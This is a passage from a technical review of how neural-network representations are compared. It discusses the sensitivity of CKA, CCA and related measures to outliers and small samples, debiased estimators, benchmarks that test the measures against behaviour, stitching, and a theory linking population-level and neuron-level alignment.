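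SVCCA removes this protection once the outlier explains 99% of a layer's variance, because it then keeps only the direction that singles out the outlier. In the example, this requires the outlier's activations to be about 1,000 times the typical length. PWCCA is also more sensitive to the outlier than plain CCA, because it gives that direction much of the weight.

The table gives the limits for layers of 100 equally variable neurons, 10,000 inputs and an extreme outlier that drives every neuron in the positive direction.

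| Index | Identical layers, outlier in one | Unrelated layers, same outlier in both |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average matched correlation | about 0 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | at least 0.99 | about 0.09 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | about 0.1 | 1 |

Mean CCA, which did worst at finding corresponding layers in convolutional networks, is the least affected by outliers.

### Changing CKA without changing the function

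Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a more general result, in which any group of inputs may move. Suppose a share ρ of the inputs, at most half, stays in place while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original layer and the altered copy tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s² × √D.

Here m is the mean activation vector of the inputs that stayed in place, and s² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which measures how many directions the layer effectively uses. It equals d when the variance is spread evenly over d directions. Moving all inputs but one has the same effect as moving that one, so ρ = 1/n covers the case of a single outlier.

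Such a shift might not change the network's output. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, that layer computes exactly what it did before.

Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube did not change, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell, except at a very small σ, but a σ that small makes the index less informative in general.

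They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 10,000 images. They shifted the activations for every image in one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly with either set. Shifting the activations for a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they were moved very far.

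Davari and colleagues then changed the CKA scores between a network's layers by training it further, while keeping its outputs. They started with a classifier that was 85.9% accurate and a table of the CKA between every pair of its layers.

| Target | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Raise CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4 |
| Raise CKA between all layers | 85.5 |
| Lower CKA between all layers | 85.4 |

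They could even make the table look like a Christmas tree or a sword while keeping accuracy about the same. They found that, in the last hidden layer of the network whose scores they had raised, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. The training objective did not explicitly require this shift, but it is the kind that the theorem describes.

These experiments show that CKA can be a poor guide to function, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces such shifts. Davari and colleagues say the shifts may never arise in many applications, and are most concerned about models whose training procedure is unknown.

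A low score after a class has moved may also be correct, because linear CKA compares distances and the distances between classes did change. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats the test and argues that the two versions should nevertheless count as identical for classification, since the classes remain separable.

CKA can also be high between layers that differ in function. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorized random labels and with an untrained network. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked very different, and simple classifiers trained on these layers' activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

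### A few images can dominate a layer

Outliers also arise without any manipulation. In networks that are large relative to their training set, tables of CKA between layers often show a block of many consecutive layers with high similarity to one another. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images.

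Within a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance in every layer, so CKA between two layers is roughly the squared correlation between their first components. A few images have projections onto the first component that are orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

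Layers within one network share their outlying images, so they look almost identical, while layers of two networks with different outlying images look very dissimilar. Both effects follow from the derivation. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs they came from, so the network does respond to background colour and the dominant images are not measurement errors. But it would be a mistake to infer from the block that the network's layers treat images in general alike.

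However, the network does not seem to need this response. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance, the blocks vanished, accuracy did not fall, and different training runs became more similar. Training with randomly altered colours also weakened the blocks. All the kernels they tried were sensitive to the dominant images, but linear CKA produced the strongest blocks.

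### Outlying neurons and very large activations

An outlying neuron has extreme outputs on many inputs, not just one. Centering subtracts the neuron's mean output, so the neuron affects the score only if its outputs vary across inputs. If one neuron's outputs are scaled up in a layer of d uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the CKA between the original and changed layers approaches 1/√d as the scaling factor grows, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Correlation matching and CCA scores do not change because they ignore the scale of each neuron.

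*POUR* calls CKA stable partly because a small stretch of a layer changes the score only slightly. Stretching one neuron of the base toy layer by 10% lowers CKA from 1 to 0.996, but stretching it tenfold lowers it to 0.714. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can get arbitrarily close to zero even when two networks compute the same function and satisfy the paper's criterion for exact alignment, for example because they scale or duplicate features differently.

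Language models have both outlying neurons and outlying inputs, where each token counts as an input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes outlier features, which are coordinates with large values on many tokens, from massive activations, which occur on very few tokens. It found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which shared a coordinate with the massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an activation as massive if it is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

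*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that very large activations tend to occur at the start of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They also persist through the middle layers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier features in the last layer help models predict frequent words.

The size of these activations varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40 in the final layers. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance, while models without such activations needed hundreds.

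CKA can therefore be misleadingly high or low when two language models are compared token by token. If both models have massive activations on the first token of every text, CKA may be close to 1 even if they share little else. If only one model has them, CKA may be close to 0. Consistent with the second case, Cárdenas Piepereit found a very low CKA between two trained language models and attributed it to such activations.

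*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) handles the problem by removing the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is straightforward when comparing a model's activations on clean and altered text, because the coordinates are the same in both. Between different models, the five coordinates need not correspond. The model may also rely on the removed coordinates, since disabling a few outlier coordinates significantly disrupts BERT.

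### Too few inputs

With few inputs, even random data can look similar. If two layers have p₁ and p₂ neurons with independent random outputs, their ordinary linear CKA over n inputs is approximately

1 / √((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)).

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables. Each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, which is always positive and grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The other entries are positive or negative at random and grow only with the square root of that number. When neurons far outnumber inputs, both tables are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes them similar to each other.

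The unbiased estimator, which comes from Le Song and colleagues, leaves out the diagonals. Let K and L be the two tables before centering, with their diagonals set to zero. The numerator of CKA becomes

[tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀKL1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms replace the usual centering, which would reintroduce each input's similarity to itself through the means. Applying the same formula to each table paired with itself gives the two quantities in the denominator. The resulting score, called debiased CKA, can be negative. Only its three parts are strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

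Ordinary CKA between the toy layers [a, b] and [a, c] is 0.5, but that score comes entirely from diagonal entries. Debiased CKA is −0.5 even though the layers share a neuron, because four inputs are too few for a reliable estimate.

The next table shows the scores to expect from two unrelated random layers of equal width with 1,000 inputs.

| Neurons per layer | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA | Mean squared CCA | Correlation with best partner |
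|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

CCA reaches 1 once there are as many neurons as inputs, which follows from a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. Neuron matching is much less affected, because the highest chance correlation grows very slowly with the number of neurons.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of neurons, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. They describe ordinary CKA as tending to 1, but in this set-up the formula gives a rise from 0.07 to only 0.71, because a score near 1 requires both layers to be very wide and the first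 matrix has only as many neurons as inputs.

They also compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains, then shuffled the images so that the classifier and brain responses no longer matched. With brain scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. With magnetic recordings, it was the same for both. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered scans. Only the debiased scores showed the known pattern in which early brain regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers.

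Debiasing also lets researchers compute CKA over many images without storing all the activations at once. Nguyen and colleagues average each part of CKA over batches of 256 images before taking the ratio. With the unbiased estimator, the result converges to the same value for any batch size.

### Too few neurons

Debiased CKA can still be too low if the recorded neurons are only a sample of a larger population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that if all neurons have equal variance, its expected value is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

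1 / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of sampled neurons, and D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. With 200 neurons from each of two populations that are perfectly aligned and use 300 dimensions, debiased CKA would be about 0.40 instead of 1.

This bias comes from the denominator. To compare a layer with itself, CKA adds up the squared dot products between all pairs of its neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. These self-pairs are always large, and they make up a larger share of the sum when there are few neurons. The numerator has no such pairs if the two samples are independent. Chun and colleagues therefore leave out the self-pairs and divide by q(q − 1) instead of q², in addition to correcting for inputs.

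They tested this on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region should have a CKA of 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1. When comparing the two monkeys, the new estimator gave a CKA of about 0.6 for V1, an early visual region, and about 0.3 for IT, a late one.

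Chun and colleagues also show that debiased CKA still depends on the number of neurons when the true CKA is positive. Murphy and colleagues had concluded that it does not, because it gave 0 for their random matrices regardless of the number of neurons. But the bias multiplies the true value, which was 0 for those matrices, so it had no effect on the score.

Although every neuron of an artificial network is available, this correction matters when researchers sample neurons to save computation, and perhaps also when they compare networks of different widths. If the neurons of separately trained networks were random draws from one common population with 50 effective dimensions, CKA between two networks would be about 0.57 with 64 neurons each and 0.91 with 512. Some of the greater similarity between wider networks could therefore be a sampling effect. For 1,000 features in superposition in 100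 neurons, the formula gives 0.09, close to Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.1.

### Noise in the training data

Noise and sample size can also change the representations themselves, and estimators should not correct for this change. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate data sets with independent noise. They measured how well close neighbours in one network predict close neighbours in the other, a method they prefer to CKA for strongly curved representations.

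Pairs of networks trained on cleaner data were more similar. As the amount of training data varied, similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit all its training examples. For a simple linear network, Umar and Laio derived the correlation between the two learned representations. If the signal has five times the variance of the noise, the correlation is 0.36 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0 with equal numbers, and 0.83 with twice as many examples. Classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern, with wrong labels acting as the noise.

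In some conditions, networks trained on clean data resembled each other more than networks trained on noisy data did, even though both groups made equally good predictions. A low score between two runs may therefore reflect a real difference caused by noisy or limited training data.

### Checking a score

The simplest check is to shuffle the order of the inputs for one layer and recompute the score many times. If the original score is not clearly higher than the shuffled scores, it is not evidence of similarity. This check detects inflation from too few inputs but not from a shared outlier. Shuffling separates the outlier in one layer from its counterpart in the other, so CKA falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the original score looks highly significant.

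To detect outliers, one can compute the share of variance that the first principal component explains in each layer and see which inputs have the largest projections onto it. One can then repeat the comparison without the top 1% and 10% of these inputs. Reporting the scores with and without them is better than silently deleting them, since they may show something real about the network.

Untrained networks with the same architecture provide another baseline. This baseline matters most in the early layers, where an untrained network can have a high CKA with a trained one.

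One can check whether there are enough inputs by doubling their number and seeing whether the score changes. Tokens from the same text, or positions within the same image, are not independent, so a million rows of activations from a few hundred images may still be a small sample. CCA needs many more inputs than neurons. The debiased estimator is a sensible default for CKA.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. Differences between their scores can help locate a problem. A high CKA with a low CCA suggests that the layers share only a few strong directions or a few outlying inputs. If there are enough inputs, a low CKA with a high CCA suggests that the layers span similar subspaces but differ in scale, or that one of them contains an outlier.

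## How the measures compare when tested against known differences

Nobody knows how similar two trained layers are, so researchers test similarity measures indirectly. They check whether a measure gives lower scores to layers from networks that make different predictions. They also build a difference into the networks, for example by training some of them on random labels, and see whether the measure recovers it. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching check also relies on a known difference, the depth of each layer.

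As Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey, networks that behave differently must have dissimilar representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike can still have dissimilar representations. Almudévar and Ortega found this asymmetry in their image models. As their similarity score approached 1, two layers became almost certain to support nearly equal accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also supported nearly equal accuracy. Even an ideal measure would therefore correlate only partly with behaviour.

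### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran the first systematic test of these measures against network behaviour. They compared linear CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance, which is the distance between two layers after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

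One test of specificity used pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. Such models behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be close, but PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA placed the two layer 7s closer to each other than to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes did less well than CKA, because two layers of one model had to be four or five layers apart before the distance between them exceeded the distance between corresponding layers of the two models.

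To test sensitivity, researchers removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the remaining activations to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the removal as detectable once it changed the layer by more than the distance between two models trained with different random seeds.

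| Measure | Components removed before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's poor result follows from the way it weights directions. Suppose only the k strongest directions of a layer remain, and λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the original directions. Comparing the reduced layer with the original, with both scaled to norm 1, gives

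linear CKA = √[(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)]

Procrustes distance² = 2 − 2√[(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)].

In a layer with 10 directions of variance 10 and 90 directions of variance 1, removing the 90 weak directions discards 47% of the variance but lowers CKA only to 0.96, because CKA gives weak directions little weight. The Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.74, out of a maximum of 1.41, and the mean canonical correlation, counted over all 100 original directions, falls to 0.1. Ding and colleagues suggest that PWCCA failed the specificity test because CCA gives weak directions too much weight, and these are the directions that a new seed mainly changes.

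Both tests assume that a change of seed is unimportant. Ding and colleagues then replaced this assumption with measurements. In each set of layers, they used the layer with the highest accuracy as a reference. They measured how far every other layer was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then computed the rank correlation between the two. They used a probe's accuracy for some sets and the whole model's accuracy on unusual inputs for others.

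| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
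| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14: training seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

The third row covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures tracked these differences, even though the activations came only from ordinary sentences. PWCCA, which had looked too sensitive to the seed in the specificity test, did best, so some of the variation it detected between seeds was a real difference in function.

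Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was close to the best measure in most tests, while CKA and PWCCA each did clearly worse in some. However, its lead is small. Averaged over the language tests, the correlations were 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. No measure did well in the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures.

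### A benchmark of 24 measures

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. For the two behavioural tests out of six, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed and checked whether similarity tracked the differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four tests use built-in differences: random labels, artificial clues in the training data that give away the label, altered training inputs, and the distance between layers within one network.

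No measure ranked first in every domain. Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The best measure overall on images was Jaccard similarity, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two layers have in common. Procrustes always ranked in the top half.

The table gives two of the tests for one architecture per domain: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for text and ResNet18 for images. The output columns give the rank correlation between each measure and the differences in the networks' output probabilities. The label columns show how well each measure separates networks trained on different amounts of label noise, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The chance level depends on the number of groups and is 0.44 for two groups of five networks.

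| Measure | Outputs: graphs | Outputs: text | Outputs: images | Labels: graphs | Labels: text | Labels: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| One-to-one matching, correlation | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
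| One-to-one matching, distance | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Semi-matching | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

(The benchmark calls semi-matching "soft correlation match", but it is not the soft matching of Khosla and Williams.)

Neuron matching did better than the population measures on some of the benchmark's tests. Semi-matching tracked the outputs of the image networks better than any other measure tested. The one-to-one distance separated the graph networks by label noise much better than CKA, though it did not track their outputs at all.

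Single entries are weak evidence because ten networks give only 45 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.3 to be distinguishable from zero. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports fuller results from the same benchmark, in which the measures' rankings change between architectures even within one domain. On one set of images, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.36 for ResNet18, −0.07 for ResNet34 and −0.26 for a small vision transformer. For one-to-one correlation matching, the figures were 0.21, 0.13 and 0.35.

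#### Networks that share a starting point

In the language tests, Klabunde and colleagues used BERT models pretrained with different seeds. For ALBERT (a variant of BERT) and SmolLM2, they fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model. This further complicates the results for neuron matching, because the neurons of those copies correspond one to one from the start. The table gives the correlations with output differences on two tasks, judging the relation between two sentences (MNLI) and judging film reviews (SST-2).

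| Measure | Task | BERT, separate pretraining | ALBERT, shared pretraining | SmolLM2, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching, correlation | MNLI | −0.27 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one matching, distance | MNLI | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA | MNLI | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| One-to-one matching, correlation | SST-2 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| One-to-one matching, distance | SST-2 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
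| Linear CKA | SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Matching never had a clearly positive correlation for the separately pretrained models, but it often did for those with a shared origin, where it sometimes beat CKA by a wide margin. This pattern would be expected if matching works only when the neuron axes already agree, but the architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a good benchmark result for neuron matching may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

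#### Comparing several layers at once

Khandait and Gerken also propose new measures that use more than one layer. They start from CKA's centered table of similarities between inputs, whose rows sum to zero. They shrink the table enough that adding 1/n to every entry, where n is the number of inputs, turns each row into probabilities that sum to 1. The table then describes a random walk that is more likely to move between inputs that the layer represents as similar. This conversion alone leaves CKA unchanged, because centering removes the added constant and CKA does not depend on overall scale. But the tables of several layers can now be multiplied together, so that the walk takes one step in each layer, and two networks can be compared by computing CKA between their products.

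On the film-review task, this multi-layer CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy differences between BERT models, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA and 0.35 for the best older measure. It also scored higher on Ding and colleagues' challenge cases, with 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the numerical test, compared with earlier bests of about 0.24 and 0.12. On MNLI, it predicted accuracy differences less well than ordinary CKA for all three language models. Khandait and Gerken used different layers for different tests and architectures and discuss which choices worked best, so some of the gains may come from the choice of layers.

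### Behaviour and model families

Networks that differ only in their seed behave so similarly that they provide little variation for a measure to track. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) therefore compared 19 image models of different kinds, some untrained. They trained a linear classifier on a late layer of each model and recorded its decisions on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. They then correlated the similarities between the models' layers with the similarities between the models' decisions.

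The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.64 for linear CKA and 0.52 for RSA, but only 0.26 for linear prediction of one layer from the other and 0.19 for CCA. Bo and colleagues recommend measures that preserve the overall geometry of a layer. Linear maps are flexible enough to hide large differences. For example, they could be used to predict the activations of untrained networks well from those of trained ones.

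The untrained models probably account for much of this agreement. To measure how well a score separates two groups, Bo and colleagues use

d′ = (mean similarity within groups − mean similarity between groups) / pooled standard deviation.

The d′ for separating trained from untrained models was 3.70 with Procrustes and 0.53 with CCA. Every behavioural measure also separated these two groups clearly. A similarity measure can therefore correlate strongly with behaviour just by separating trained from untrained models, without ranking the trained models correctly.

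Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.6, while the best behavioural measure reached only 0.65. Soft matching evidently detects differences between architectures that barely appear in the models' decisions.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* tests similarity measures against known differences between models. It groups 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet, into families by architecture and by whether their training used labels. A good measure should give higher scores to pairs of models from the same family than to pairs from different families.

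| Measure | Separation of model families (d′) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

RSA and CKA give similar results because they are mathematically equivalent with suitable centering. Among the methods that fit a map from one layer to the other, those with more flexible maps separated model families less well. Soft matching separated them best, followed by rotation and then an arbitrary linear map. An arbitrary linear map can align almost any two good image models, so the fit is a poor guide to which family they belong to.

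Procrustes is better than soft matching at telling trained networks from untrained ones, but worse at telling architectures apart. CKA does well at both, which is a stronger argument for using it than either result alone.

#### Combining the measures

The same study used similarity network fusion, a method from genetics, to combine all seven measures. Each measure supplies a graph that links more similar models more strongly. The method repeatedly replaces each graph with the average of the others, filtered through the graph's own nearest-neighbour links. This keeps links supported by several measures and weakens isolated ones. The fused graph reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Simply averaging the scores gave no such gain.

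The fused graph also grouped the models differently from any single measure. Most notably, models trained without labels formed one cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

The figure of 12.42 overstates how much new information the combination adds. Repeatedly passing similarities through nearest-neighbour links sharpens clusters by construction and would probably raise d′ even for a single measure. Plain averaging does not sharpen clusters this way, so it is not a sufficient control. A fused score also does not show whether two models share neurons, geometry or only a subspace, and the study recommends the individual measures for that question.

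### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Stitching tests function more directly, by checking whether one network can do its task with another network's activations. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues compared two ways of finding the map that connects the networks. Direct matching uses least squares to find the linear map that brings the first network's activations closest to the second's. Task-loss matching instead trains the map so that the combined network gives the right outputs.

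Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of image networks that differed only in their starting weights. With task-loss matching, the combined ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers, and 80% as accurate at the worst one. Direct matching, which fits the map by least squares, did well at some layers but failed completely at others. So a map can reproduce the activations about as closely as any linear map could and still lose information the later layers need. This is probably because least squares, like CKA, gives little weight to directions with little variance. In a related experiment, they found that the variance along a direction does not correspond directly to how much the direction matters for the task, which is also a problem for SVCCA because it drops the directions with the least variance.

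For the same reason, CKA does not predict how well a stitched network performs. Csiszárik and colleagues report that stitchings with high accuracy can have quite different CKA scores. They also cite a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which networks learned several tasks in turn. In that study, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

The experiments also help to explain why Li and colleagues' earlier linear maps between networks predicted poorly in the deeper layers. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute such failures to training that gets stuck in a poor solution, and they avoided them by starting from the least-squares map. This supports the suspicion that the earlier maps predicted poorly because of how they were fitted, not because the networks lacked shared features.

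Stitching is easy to pass, which is the opposite of CKA's weakness. The combined network lost surprisingly little accuracy even when Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of celebrities. The trained map can keep the information the second network uses and discard the rest, so stitching can succeed without the two layers being alike, as long as the first contains enough information. The combined networks lost more accuracy when Godfrey and colleagues allowed the map only to reorder and rescale neurons.

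### The same score with different neurons

If a population measure ignores how a computation is divided among neurons, two networks should be able to score as near-identical while their neurons do different things. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tried to construct such a case in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a second training objective to half of them. This objective groups neurons by the digit they prefer, then makes their responses more alike within groups and less alike between groups. In the resulting layer, each neuron specialises in one digit, whereas neurons in an ordinary network respond to several digits in varying degrees.

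They trained 20 networks of each kind and compared them with the ordinary ones. The Gromov–Wasserstein similarity in the table represents each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses, and measures how closely the distances between neurons in one network can be matched to those in the other.

| Score | Ordinary networks | Digit specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
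| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes (variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The networks also reached their decisions differently. The specialist networks used sets of neurons that overlapped less between digits, and neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other.

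Bertram and colleagues found a related problem in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Comparing a well-chosen 5% of the neurons with the full set was enough to bring most population-level scores close to their maximum. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% was enough. A high score between two populations therefore may not show what most of the neurons do.

The best reply to this critique is that CKA, RSA and Procrustes ignore rotations by design. Nobody proposed them as evidence that two networks use the same circuits, as Bertram and colleagues acknowledge. On this view, the experiment confirms a known property rather than revealing a defect. It also shows that training can produce such networks, although here it took an objective designed for the purpose.

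The population measures do detect the change to some extent. When Bertram and colleagues made the second objective five times as strong, CKA with the ordinary network fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, while accuracy stayed at about 98%.

The evidence that the specialists behave differently is weaker than the evidence that they are organised differently. On strongly blurred digits, they were right 28.2% of the time and the ordinary networks 31.8%, a difference that just reached significance. The difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The added objective both made neurons more selective and changed their connections, so one cannot tell which change affected behaviour. Bertram and colleagues have not yet tested the Gromov–Wasserstein score on networks whose circuits are known to differ.

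### What remains untested about neuron matching

Ding and colleagues did not include neuron matching in their tests, and Csiszárik and colleagues and Bertram and colleagues left it out of their comparisons with CKA. The digit specialists in Bertram and colleagues' study would make a good test case, because a matching score should fall when neurons that respond to several digits become specialists. Nobody has shown how large the fall would be, or whether it would exceed the ordinary variation between seeds.

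The behaviour-based tests that did include matching put it at a disadvantage. ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, and Bo and colleagues use a late layer with a linear classifier on top. A linear classifier can compensate for any rotation of its inputs. For example, the base and rotated toy layers support exactly the same decisions, yet their matched correlation is only 0.707. In a behavioural test, this low score counts as an error, although the neurons do differ. Bo and colleagues similarly note of their own results that the responses of single neurons could matter a great deal if the readout used only a few neurons at a time.

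Tests based on model families avoid this problem, and soft matching does well on them. But families also differ in layer width and nonlinearity, both of which can affect a matching score even if the learned features are the same. The study of 35 models also computes its soft-matching score by blending neurons before correlating them, which rewards some mixing.

A direct test would need networks whose matching neurons are known. Kapoor and colleagues ran such a test on simulated layers that contained 100 true pairs among noise neurons. In trained networks, one could take two fine-tuned copies of the same model, shuffle the neurons of one, mix a known share of them by rotation, and check whether a measure finds the intact pairs. This test would matter most in hidden layers followed by a ReLU, because later layers cannot simply undo the mixing there.

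## When agreement between populations implies agreement between neurons

If reordering the neurons of one layer turns it exactly into another, CCA and linear CKA both give the pair a perfect score, because neither depends on neuron order. But a perfect score doesn't imply that such a reordering exists. The rotated toy layer scores 1 against the base on both indexes, but its best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of only 0.707.

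Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the converse does hold for efficient networks that solve hard tasks. They prove that if two networks agree as populations at two adjacent layers, every neuron whose nonlinearity makes a distinct difference to the next layer has a counterpart in the other network. The title refers to an informal principle that Yamins and Rosa Cao proposed in 2024, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike.

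### Weak and strong alignment

The theory compares neurons by their values before the nonlinearity. A layer computes z = Wh + b from the previous layer's outputs h, then applies a ReLU or a softplus to each coordinate of z. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. Let zᴬ and zᴮ be the values of z in networks A and B.

The layers are weakly aligned if there is an affine map E that never sends two different points to the same point and satisfies

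zᴮ = E(zᴬ) for every input.

They are strongly aligned if, in addition, every neuron j in A has its own partner k in B with

zᴮₖ = αzᴬⱼ for every input.

The factor α can be any nonzero number for ReLU networks and must be 1 for softplus networks.

Weakly aligned layers span the same response patterns once centered, so all their canonical correlations are 1, though their CKA may be low.

### Why a kink needs a partner

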